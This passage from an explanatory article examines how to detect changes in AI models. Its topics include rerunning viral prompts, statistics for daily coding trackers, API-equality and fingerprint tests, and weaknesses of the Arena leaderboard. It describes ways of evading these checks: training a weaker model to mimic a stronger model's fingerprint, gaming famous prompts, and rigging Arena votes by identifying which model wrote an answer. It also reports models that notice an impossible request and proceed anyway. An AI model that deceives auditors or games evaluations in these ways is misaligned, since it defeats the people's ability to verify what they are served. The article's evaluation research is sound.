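A screenshot may also leave out what caused the failure, such as custom instructions or an hour of earlier conversation. Gemma's average frustration score in the long conversations rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Someone who pasted only the last message of such a conversation into a new chat would probably get a calm reply and might wrongly conclude the screenshot was fake.

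### What reruns can settle

Repeating a prompt under the same conditions gives the missing failure rate, but a few clean runs prove less than people tend to think. As with a zero count of "absolutely right", the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$, where *p* is now the failure rate. Setting this equal to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

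The bound for ten clean runs is about 26%, so a model that gets the question wrong a quarter of the time could still answer correctly on every run of a test like Wunderlich's. For the four clean runs in the hardprompts test, the bound is 53%. It falls to 3% for Sonnet 4.6's 100 clean runs, and getting it below 1% takes about 300.

The same arithmetic applies to models that fail every time. Wunderlich writes that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never chose driving, but a model that fails ten out of ten runs could still have a success rate of up to 26%. The evidence against Sonnet 4.5 is stronger because the model failed all ten of Wunderlich's runs and all 20 of Jo's.

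These bounds apply only to the conditions of the test. The open model gpt-oss-120B chose driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, but it favored driving on all six phrasings of the car wash question in *The Model Says Walk*. The two tests differed in distance, wording and the way the model had to answer, and any of these could explain the different results.

The scoring needs checking too. Jo's first scoring program searched the replies for "walk" and "drive" and marked any reply that discussed both as ambiguous. Every version of the prompt scored 0%, including the ones that worked.

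### How famous prompts wear out

A correct answer to a famous prompt is weaker evidence of a model's ability. Articles that explain the trick can end up in the training data of later models, and a model that searches the web can find them immediately. When Opper gave Perplexity's Sonar Pro the car wash question, the model answered that one should take the car and cited write-ups of the test. The heise article *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that Gemini and Meta AI gave the right answer and had information about the blog post on the subject.

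Developers can also suppress an embarrassing output, as OpenAI did with Codex's goblins. The underlying weakness may remain after any of these fixes. The wording also changes as a prompt spreads. Kevin's prompt used 50 meters, but the test suite that Jo followed used 100, which Jo suspected made the question slightly easier. An apparent improvement between two tests may therefore come from a change in the question.

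Testers can check whether training on a popular prompt has made it less useful as a test by trying new variants. For years, Willison has asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture written in code, and readers keep asking whether AI companies train for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison answered that a company that did so would get caught, because its model would draw a suspiciously good pelican but do worse on other animals and vehicles.

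Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran this check with eight animals and six vehicles. Seven models drew each of the 48 combinations three times, and another model rated the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd. That might only mean that pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw, so Castillo also predicted each model's score for the pelican on a bicycle from the difficulty of the subject and how well the model drew pelicans on other vehicles and other animals on bicycles. No model beat its prediction by more than chance could explain. GLM-5.2 came closest, scoring 0.35 points above its prediction.

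This is good evidence against blatant training on the prompt, but weaker evidence against subtle training, because the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points. The calculation also compares each company with the average of all seven, so it would miss a boost they all shared. A company that trained on drawings of animals on vehicles in general would improve across the whole grid, which Castillo's method can't distinguish from ordinary skill.

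SaliTrap, introduced in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* by Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a set of variants on the car wash prompt. It contains 1,145 requests that hide an impossibility among distracting numbers, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, noticing the problem and declining to go ahead in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. In many failures, the model recognized the problem but carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44% of all cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these scores don't show how well the best current ones would do.

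Opus 4.6 chose driving in all ten of Wunderlich's runs of the car wash question but scored 44.5% on SaliTrap. This gap doesn't show that it had memorized the car wash answer, because it would probably have scored lower on SaliTrap even if the question had never become known. Wu, Xue and colleagues deliberately kept requests that a strong model had failed, and a model has to challenge these requests instead of picking one of two options.

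A fairer check would use unpublished variants of about the same difficulty as the original question, such as whether to walk or drive to a garage 80 meters away for new tires. Testers would give the original and the variants to models released before and after the original became famous. Suppose the older models got 10% right on each, and the newer ones got 95% right on the original and 40% on the variants. General improvement would then account for about 30 points of the 85-point gain on the original, and the other 55 would be specific to the famous question.

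## Repeated tests run by outsiders

Rerunning a viral prompt shows how often a model fails now, but finding out whether the model has got worse requires comparing results from two dates. The first famous attempt at such a comparison, in 2023, started an argument about what a falling score means.

### GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI released one version of GPT-4 in March 2023 and another in June, and for a while developers could use either. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both versions the same questions. One test asked whether a number such as 17,077 was prime and told the model to think step by step. In the first edition of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Users who had been complaining about GPT-4 for months treated this as proof that they were right. But in Scientific American's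 *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou called it "very difficult to say, in general," whether the models were getting better or worse.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither really checked for divisors, so a test made up only of primes was bound to show a collapse in accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Capabilities come mostly from a long and expensive first stage of training that companies don't repeat for the same model. Behavior depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheap and which companies do regularly.

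Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composite numbers in a revised edition that October, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The June version classified 98.7% of all the numbers as composite. The March version got 97.6% of the primes and 70.4% of the composites right, but it could have done so without much skill at identifying primes. The new composites were a random selection from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that classified numbers with those endings as composite and all others as prime would also have scored about 84%.

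A second arithmetic task required a number as the answer, so a bias toward "yes" or "no" couldn't determine the score. The March version scored 83.6% with the instruction to think step by step and 27.0% without it. The June version scored 35.2% with the instruction and 32.0% without it. Its answers with the instruction averaged 10 characters, so it evidently no longer wrote out its reasoning when told to. This is consistent with a change in behavior, but nobody showed that a different prompt would have brought the June version back to 83.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study contained no evidence of lost capability, but it also didn't prove that the capability had survived.

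In the coding test of 50 problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. After the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. The same answers therefore show a collapse or an improvement, depending on whether the grader removes the marks first. A developer whose software ran GPT-4's output directly would have seen a collapse, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that changes like this break people's products.

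Chen and colleagues also measured how much a single version's answers varied between runs. When they ran an opinion survey twice on the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed. Few later studies include this check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several later studies, none of which reports the smallest change its method could detect. In one, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the mix of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

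The GPT-4 scores are out of date, but the questions about their graders, baselines and noise apply equally to the daily trackers of 2026.

### Fifty coding tasks a day

MarginLab, a company that describes itself as independent of the model providers, runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In each task, the model has to change a real software project so that it passes tests the model hasn't seen. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the company started the project in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem. MarginLab uses Claude Code as customers get it and adds no harness of its own, so either a bad update to Claude Code or a change in the model can lower the score. It also records tokens, cost, running time and tool calls, which can reveal a change even when the pass rate stays the same. The company runs a tracker for Codex as well.

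In late January 2026, the tracker showed that Claude Code, then using Opus 4.5, had passed 54% of 655 runs over the previous 30 days, compared with a baseline of 58%. MarginLab labeled the drop statistically significant. A link to the tracker drew 760 points on Hacker News, according to frontpage's copy of the thread. Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, objected that scores from 50 tasks run once a day can vary a lot by chance. Press would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaged the scores.

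Press's design would take 30 to 60 times as many runs as MarginLab's 50 a day. MarginLab's developer estimated that those 50 would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, so the company used a $200-a-month subscription instead. At the same price per run, Press's design would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. Even DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day for $5 a day, stopped after 40 days because of the cost, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

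Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic then wrote in the thread that the company had introduced a fault in Claude Code's harness on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. A fault lasting two or three days is a poor explanation for a 30-day decline, though readers could easily take his comment as confirmation that the tracker had worked.

A fall of 4 points over 655 runs means about 26 fewer passes. At 50 runs a day, the fault would have affected 100 to 150 runs. To account for all 26 passes, it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by 17 to 26 points, to between 32% and 41%. One person in the thread quoted a score of 50%, apparently for a single day. Three days at 50% would have meant 12 fewer passes and lowered the 30-day score by less than two points. The fault may explain part of the fall, but it would have had to be severe to explain all of it. Shihipar didn't say how much the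 fault affected results.

The 30-day label could also mislead, because 655 runs at 50 a day is only about thirteen days of testing. If those days came late in the month, the fault would have affected a larger share of the testing period than "30 days" suggests, though the arithmetic above already allows for this.

### How many runs a comparison needs

At a pass rate of 58%, the 95% interval for 50 runs is about 14 points either way. For 655 runs it is 3.8 points either way, so a fall of 4 points is just significant, with a p-value of about 0.04.

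This calculation treats the 58% baseline as exact, as if MarginLab had run Claude Code an unlimited number of times before January. If the baseline came from another 655 runs, it would have its own error, and the margin for the difference between the two scores would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times 0.42}{655}+\frac{0.54\times 0.46}{655}}\approx 0.054$$

or 5.4 points. The fall of 4 points would then be well within the range of chance, with a p-value of about 0.14. It would be compatible with anything from a real fall of 9 points to a small improvement.

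A 4-point fall would be significant only if the baseline had more than 5,000 runs. The public chart began on January 8, so unless MarginLab had tested heavily before then, its baseline was far smaller. A commenter in the Hacker News thread made the same objection, noting that the tracker seemed to check whether a new score fell outside the interval around the old one, when it should have calculated an interval for the difference.

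A tester can also work out in advance how many runs a comparison needs. If the true pass rates in the two periods are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs in each period that gives an 80% chance of a significant result is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Because the difference is squared, halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of runs:

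| Fall from 58% | Runs needed in each period | Days per period at 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 94 | 2 |
| 10 points | 390 | 8 |
| 4 points | 2,400 | 48 |
| 2 points | 9,600 | 192 |

MarginLab's daily runs can therefore detect a disastrous drop within days and a serious one in about two weeks, counting both periods being compared. Detecting a 4-point fall takes more than three months. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in early February, long before such a comparison could have finished for Opus 4.5. The January result is weak evidence of a decline, and with 655 runs in each period, the chance of detecting a real 4-point fall is only about 31%.

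MarginLab's tracker later displayed how large a change had to be to count as significant: 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. These thresholds still make sense only if MarginLab knows the baseline almost exactly. If the baseline comes from the same number of runs as the period compared with it, the thresholds should be at least 40% higher.

### Checking the score every day

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to someone who chooses a date and looks once. Users of a tracker look every day, and MarginLab calculates daily, weekly and monthly results, each with its own chance of a false alarm. Even if the tracker uses only one running total, checking it ten times at equal intervals raises the probability of at least one false alarm on an unchanged model from 5% to about 19%.

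Factories faced the same problem when they inspected products day after day, and in the 1950s statisticians developed methods for it, known as change-point detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends these methods for monitoring AI. The tester keeps a running measure of the evidence of a change and sets the alarm level so that false alarms are rare over the whole monitoring period.

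One simple version adds up the shortfalls from an expected score. If the tracker expects 58% and tolerates a shortfall of 2 points, its running total after the score *Z* on day *t* is

$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+58-Z_t-2\right)$$

A daily score of 50% adds 6 to the total and a score of 62% subtracts 6, but the total never goes below zero. If the model hasn't changed, the total tends to fall by about 2 a day, so a few unlucky scores don't affect it for long. If the model's true pass rate has fallen to 54%, the total rises by about 2 a day on average. With 50 independent runs a day and an alarm set at 43, the tracker would raise a false alarm roughly once a year for an unchanged model, and would take about three weeks on average to detect the 4-point fall in pass rate.

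This is much faster than comparing two periods, mainly because it again assumes the 58% is exact. If the unchanged model's true pass rate were 56%, false alarms would come about every two months.

AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes a public tracker that uses a change-point test to look for sustained declines. The tracker gives Claude Opus 5 seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each, and tests reasoning and tool use daily. It also runs two fixed probes every hour to catch a sudden collapse. The change-point test starts only after ten days of results on the current version of the tasks, so that it has a baseline. As of November 13, 2026, the tracker had 50 to 52 days of results for each group of tests and had found no sustained decline.

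Repeated tests like these are better evidence than a thread of complaints. The 294 coding attempts a day give a precise score on seven tasks, but those tasks are a small sample of what people do with the model, so the score is much weaker evidence about other work. AI Stupid Level also tests models through the providers' public APIs, so its result doesn't cover Claude Code or the chat apps.

### Using the same tasks again and again

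MarginLab uses the same 50 tasks every day, which makes its daily scores comparable but makes the usual 95% interval too wide. The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of passing, whereas some tasks are easy and others are too hard for the model. Suppose that Claude Code always passes 25 of the 50 tasks, always fails 17, and passes each of the other eight half the time. Its average score is 58%, but only the eight uncertain tasks can change the daily score. The 95% range is then about 5.5 points either way, not 14, so a fall of 8 points in a day would be a warning sign even though it falls within the usual range.

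Other factors can make scores vary more between days than the formula predicts. All the runs on one day share a version of Claude Code, and they may share an account that Anthropic has placed in an A/B test. If that account gets an experimental setting for a week, 350 runs change together, even though most customers' Claude Code stays the same. MarginLab could replace the formula with the variation it observes over a stable period. It could also compare each task with its own past results, which would show whether a fall came from eight tasks with uncertain outcomes or from one that used to pass every day.

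Faulty tasks are another problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents examined each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final judgment, identifying 200 as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it.

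The audit found several kinds of flaw, which affect comparisons over time in different ways. Some tests require a detail that the instructions never mention, such as a particular way of implementing a feature. Correct solutions to these tasks fail every day, so the flaw doesn't create a false decline, but it hides part of a real one. If 30% of a tracker's tasks always failed for this reason, a 5.7-point fall on the sound tasks would appear as a 4-point fall overall. By the formula above, a fall that looks 30% smaller takes about twice as many runs to detect.

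Tests that check too little have a similar effect at the other end of the scale, because they pass incomplete solutions. A model could start to leave more of its work unfinished without losing points on these tasks.

A vague or misleading task can produce a false decline. If the instructions have two reasonable interpretations and the test accepts only one, the score depends on which one the model chooses. An update to Claude Code's system prompt could change that choice and lower the score, even if the new code is just as good. If the instructions contradict the test, a model that follows instructions more faithfully will score worse. GPT-4's formatting marks caused a similar false decline in 2023.

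Models pass many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because their tests are lax or because it has seen the original solutions. A random selection of 50 tasks would contain about 15 broken ones, but MarginLab chose its 50 partly to limit the effect of leaked solutions, so its subset may be better than the benchmark as a whole. The audit doesn't show that MarginLab's January decline was false, but recalculating both scores without the broken tasks would be an easy check.

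### BridgeBench's false alarm

Changing the tasks between two tests is worse than reusing imperfect ones. BridgeMind made this mistake in April 2026, when it claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 had been nerfed. Its post, quoted by BeInCrypto, reported that the model's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week.

The software and AI researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. According to VentureBeat, Claude scored 87.6% on the six shared tasks in the first test and 85.4% in the second. Most of that small difference came from a single invented answer, and BridgeMind hadn't repeated the tasks to see how often this happened. X later attached a user-written note to the post, making the same point about the two sets of tasks.

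The 87.6% and the 83.3% are both scores for the same six tasks, so BridgeBench must score them in more than one way. If the two kinds of score are roughly comparable, Claude averaged about 64% on the 24 new tasks, and nearly all of the 15-point fall came from adding harder questions.

Even without the new tasks, six tasks are far too few to show a real change. If 83.3% means five passes out of six, a 95% confidence interval suited to small samples runs from about 44% to 97%, so a second score of 68.3% could easily be due to chance.

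Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had real faults that spring, but BridgeMind's comparison is no evidence of them. BridgeMind could have avoided the mistake by reporting Opus 4.6's old and new scores on the shared tasks, or by running another model on both sets. If that model had also lost 15 points, it would have been obvious that the change in tasks caused the drop.

### Testing whether an API has changed

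A benchmark records only whether each answer passes or fails. Researchers have developed much more sensitive tests that compare the answers themselves. These tests check whether an API produces the same distribution of answers as it did before, or as a trusted copy of the model does, and they don't require an answer key.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect a few answers to each of about 25 prompts from a trusted copy, *P*, and from the API, *Q*. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which the text matches, written *k*. If both sources serve the same model, an answer from *P* should resemble an answer from *Q* as closely as it resembles another answer from *P*. The test statistic is

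$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_P')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y_Q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

Here 𝔼 means the average over many pairs of answers. The first two terms measure how similar answers from the same source are, and the last measures similarity between the sources. The result is close to zero if the sources match. The tester can shuffle the labels *P* and *Q* and recalculate the result many times to see how large a value chance alone would produce.

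With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had quantized a model or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven services differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's services failed the test, while all of Together AI's passed. Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, which the researchers disclose.

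A service can differ without being worse. The researchers found that the distance between two services accounted for only 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on a coding test. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That is a large difference, but a customer can't tell from the distance alone whether to complain.

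The method's sensitivity also depends on the conditions. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried it on quantized models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that it detected the smaller ones less than 20% of the time, often close to the 5% expected by chance. They also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different inference software, and concluded that the test couldn't be fully trusted. Such a distance is a false alarm for someone accusing a company of swapping the model, but it may be a correct result for someone who wants to know whether a deployed model has changed, since inference software can alter the answers.

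Some APIs return more than text. Along with each token they give the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest candidates, called log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues' detector, which sends the single letter "x", uses these numbers. It makes about ten requests in each of two periods, averages each token's log probability within each period, and calculates

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

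where the two *a* terms are the averages for token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens. The averaging removes most of the small fluctuations that other people's traffic causes.

Chauvin and colleagues' detector sends a one-letter prompt and checks the log probabilities of one output token. They compared it with two others on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. The probability that a detector scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one was 0.92 for theirs, 0.88 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for Model Equality Testing. Running the tests hourly for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents, $332 and $146 respectively.

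They then monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or 0.86 per service per year. None was at OpenAI, where they monitored 19 services. Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open models, which customers might expect to stay the same.

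No provider confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The number of false alarms is therefore unknown. But a shift of 12 standard deviations is hard to attribute to chance, so something in the weights, software or hardware probably changed.

The method works only where the provider returns log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the model's reply. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can make one of the two much more likely than the other, and a tester can detect this from the text alone. In laboratory trials, this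 method was about as accurate as using log probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that reads only text.

These special prompts may stop working after a model changes, and the tester then has to find new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model. It measures the evidence of a change with e-values, which are designed for repeated checking. While nothing has changed, the running total has an expected value of at most 1 and at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone looks. A tracker that raises an alarm at 20 can therefore update its page every hour and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm during that period.

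Much of the newest work concerns resellers, companies that sell indirect access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits resellers to check whether they serve the models they advertise. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes an inexpensive test that compares a reseller's answers with those of the official API. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that a provider could train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, so a passing result is reassuring only if the provider isn't trying to deceive the tester.

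### Why these tests miss faults in the harness

None of these detectors would have noticed the fault in Claude Code in January 2026 if it was confined to the harness. They send a short prompt straight to an API and read the response, which bypasses the harness. If Claude Code drops half of a user's conversation before sending it to the API, the API will process the remaining half as usual. A detector would correctly report no change in the API, but that wouldn't help the user.

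Short, fixed prompts can also miss changes that depend on what the user asks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent organizations tested Claude Fable 5, it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. A detector that sends only harmless prompts, such as the letter "x", might never trigger the fallback. If Anthropic changed the rules for rerouting, scores on ProgramBench could rise or fall sharply while the detector detected no change.

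*AgentProv* (2026) comes somewhat closer to testing how agents work. It examines which tools a model chooses and how it uses them, because services for agents may return only a structured action, and the provider's hidden instructions can change the wording of ordinary text. But it still tests the service that supplies the model, so anyone who wants to know whether Claude Code works has to run Claude Code.

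MarginLab's method is slow and expensive, but it has the advantage of detecting a fault in any layer that affects its 50 tasks. It can't identify which layer is at fault. Running a cheap API detector alongside it would help narrow down the cause. If the coding score fell and the API's answers also changed, the cause could be the weights, the servers or the provider's settings. If only the coding score fell, the harness would be the first thing to check, though a small fall could be due to chance.

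MarginLab could also keep an old version of Claude Code and run both versions on the same tasks each day. Several users in the January thread wanted something like this, and some developers had already gone back to older versions because they thought a December update had made the tool worse. A gap between the two versions would suggest that the update caused it, since both would use the same model on the same day. Detecting a gap of 4 points would still take about 2,400 runs of each version, or somewhat fewer if MarginLab compared the results task by task.

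## Leaderboards built from votes and usage

MarginLab's daily tests work only for tasks with a checkable answer. For other tasks, someone has to judge the answers, and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) has its visitors do this. They vote between answers from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast by people who already know the models' names don't count toward the rankings.

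Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. By October 2026 investors valued it at $3.1 billion, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) puts its annualized revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million. Its customers include the laboratories it ranks, which gives Arena a reason not to upset them, although a ranking nobody trusted would be worth little. Outsiders can check part of Arena's work because it publishes its ranking code and a fraction of the votes.

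### From votes to ratings

Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns the results of many pairings into one scale. It gives each model a strength *ξ* and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A}+e^{\xi_B}}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* is the same strength on the scale used for chess ratings, which is the one Arena displays. A program then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together.

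If A leads B by 100 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^−0.25), so A should win about 64% of the votes that pick a winner. With a 400-point lead, the odds are ten to one. Gaps add up, so if B also leads C by 100 points, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without testing every pair, but the ratings can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

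Only the gaps between ratings mean anything, since adding 50 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. Chen and colleagues calculated that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. The ratings recorded this progress, but they didn't measure whether people found the answers good enough. Visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period (20.6% of votes) as at the start (19.4%).

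Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes. For a model that wins about half its battles against opponents with well-established ratings, the 95% margin after *n* decisive votes is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\times\frac{400}{\ln 10}\times\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\approx\pm\frac{681}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 22 points for 1,000 votes. Getting it down to 5 points takes about 18,500. Neighbors on the leaderboard may well be closer than that, so Arena now shows a rank spread beside each model's plain rank, giving the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow.

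*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows why the spread matters. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, moved the top position from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a much weaker model. Bradley-Terry gives such upsets a lot of weight. When a model with a 90% chance of winning loses, its rating falls about nine times as much as it would have risen with a win. One of the two prompts asked for creative C++ projects to put on a student's CV, where a preference for the weaker model's answer could easily be a matter of taste. Because the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, the result doesn't mean that two votes can make a poor model look good. Anyone who read the versions as tied would not have been misled.

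### Private testing and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) made a more serious charge, that a few large companies had advantages other developers lacked. These companies could test unreleased versions of a model on the site under code names and publish only the best score. The paper found that one provider had tested 27 private versions.

Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates quality. If a company submits 27 equally good versions and each gets 1,000 votes, chance alone will spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the highest will on average be about 22 points too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. That figure is plausible, since the same rough calculation gives 14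 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. LMArena also objected that the critics' figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of variation.

Private testing has another effect, which new votes can't remove. If the 27 versions really differ, the company learns which one Arena's visitors like best and can release that one. LMArena called this good because it helps companies find their best models. Its value depends on whether the visitors' favorite is also the best model for everyone else.

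The critics also found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together accounted for 62.8% of the data from Arena, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. They then trained models on a fixed budget with varying proportions of Arena data. A moderate amount raised scores on a test called ArenaHard by 112% in relative terms, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by an AI, so the figure doesn't apply to human votes. That objection to the figure is fair, but a large gain on an Arena-style test and a small one elsewhere is what one would expect if a model had learned to give answers the judge scores highly. People's tastes are also predictable, so a model could learn to win their votes in the same way.

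Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Cohere, which led the research according to The Decoder, builds models that Arena ranks, and LMArena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for laboratories such as OpenAI and xAI. The critics put the open share of the leaderboard at 8.8%, while LMArena put it at 40.9% by including models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download.

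That same April, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had jumped to second place, and people who tried it couldn't see why. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely explanation: the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one Meta released. Even if the votes were honest, they didn't measure the model that the public got.

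Arena has since tightened its rules. The policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a provider that wants a score published at an early release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. A model first tested under a code name carries a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and reweights battles so that the models it shows most often don't distort the ratings. Providers may still test several versions privately, and only one battle in five has to be between two public models. Arena also has to trust the written confirmation, because it can't inspect the weights on a commercial provider's servers.

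### Rigged votes

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observed that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores, so there is an obvious motive to cheat. Hiding the models' names protects the votes only if voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy and then vote for a favorite whenever it appeared. The researchers worked with Arena's developers on defenses that, by their analysis, make such an attack much more expensive.

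An attacker can most easily raise the rating of a newly listed model, because it has few votes. If it has won 500 of 1,000 votes, another 50 wins raise its rating by about 17 points. But the attacker can vote for the model only when it appears in a battle. If the site drew evenly from 300 models, the model would appear in one battle in 150, so the attacker would need about 7,500 battles to cast those 50 votes.

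Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed in *Leaderboard Hacking* that an attacker can help a favorite model even in battles between two other models, by voting for the weaker one to lower a stronger rival's rating. They simulated this on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. With up to 10,000 added votes, this simple rule lifted models by as many as 15 places, and a slower method that recalculated the ratings before each vote lifted them by as many as 20. For many models, gaining two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

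An attacker can raise a model's rank with honest votes. Somebody who knows that a model is unusually good at Amharic can write every prompt in Amharic and vote for the better answer each time. A company could also enter copies of another model that loses to the company's own model but beats its rivals. Ten well-chosen copies moved one model from 19th place to 4th. Fleisig and colleagues found that these methods combined could raise a model by up to 45 places.

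The studies simulate attacks by adding votes to a fixed dataset, so they don't show whether Arena would have caught the attacker. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena discards conversations in which somebody tries to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4% of votes, and limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes about 10%. In September 2025 it also began removing votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. These filters should stop a crude attack, but an Amharic speaker who patiently cast honest votes would be hard to distinguish from any other visitor. The studies show that manipulation is possible but don't show that any company has done it.

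### What wins votes

Voters don't need to cheat for a ranking to mislead, because they have tastes that may have little to do with whether an answer is right. In August 2024, GPT-4o mini stood surprisingly high on the leaderboard and Claude surprisingly low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected style and added it to the Bradley-Terry calculation. For length, they took the difference between two answers relative to their total:

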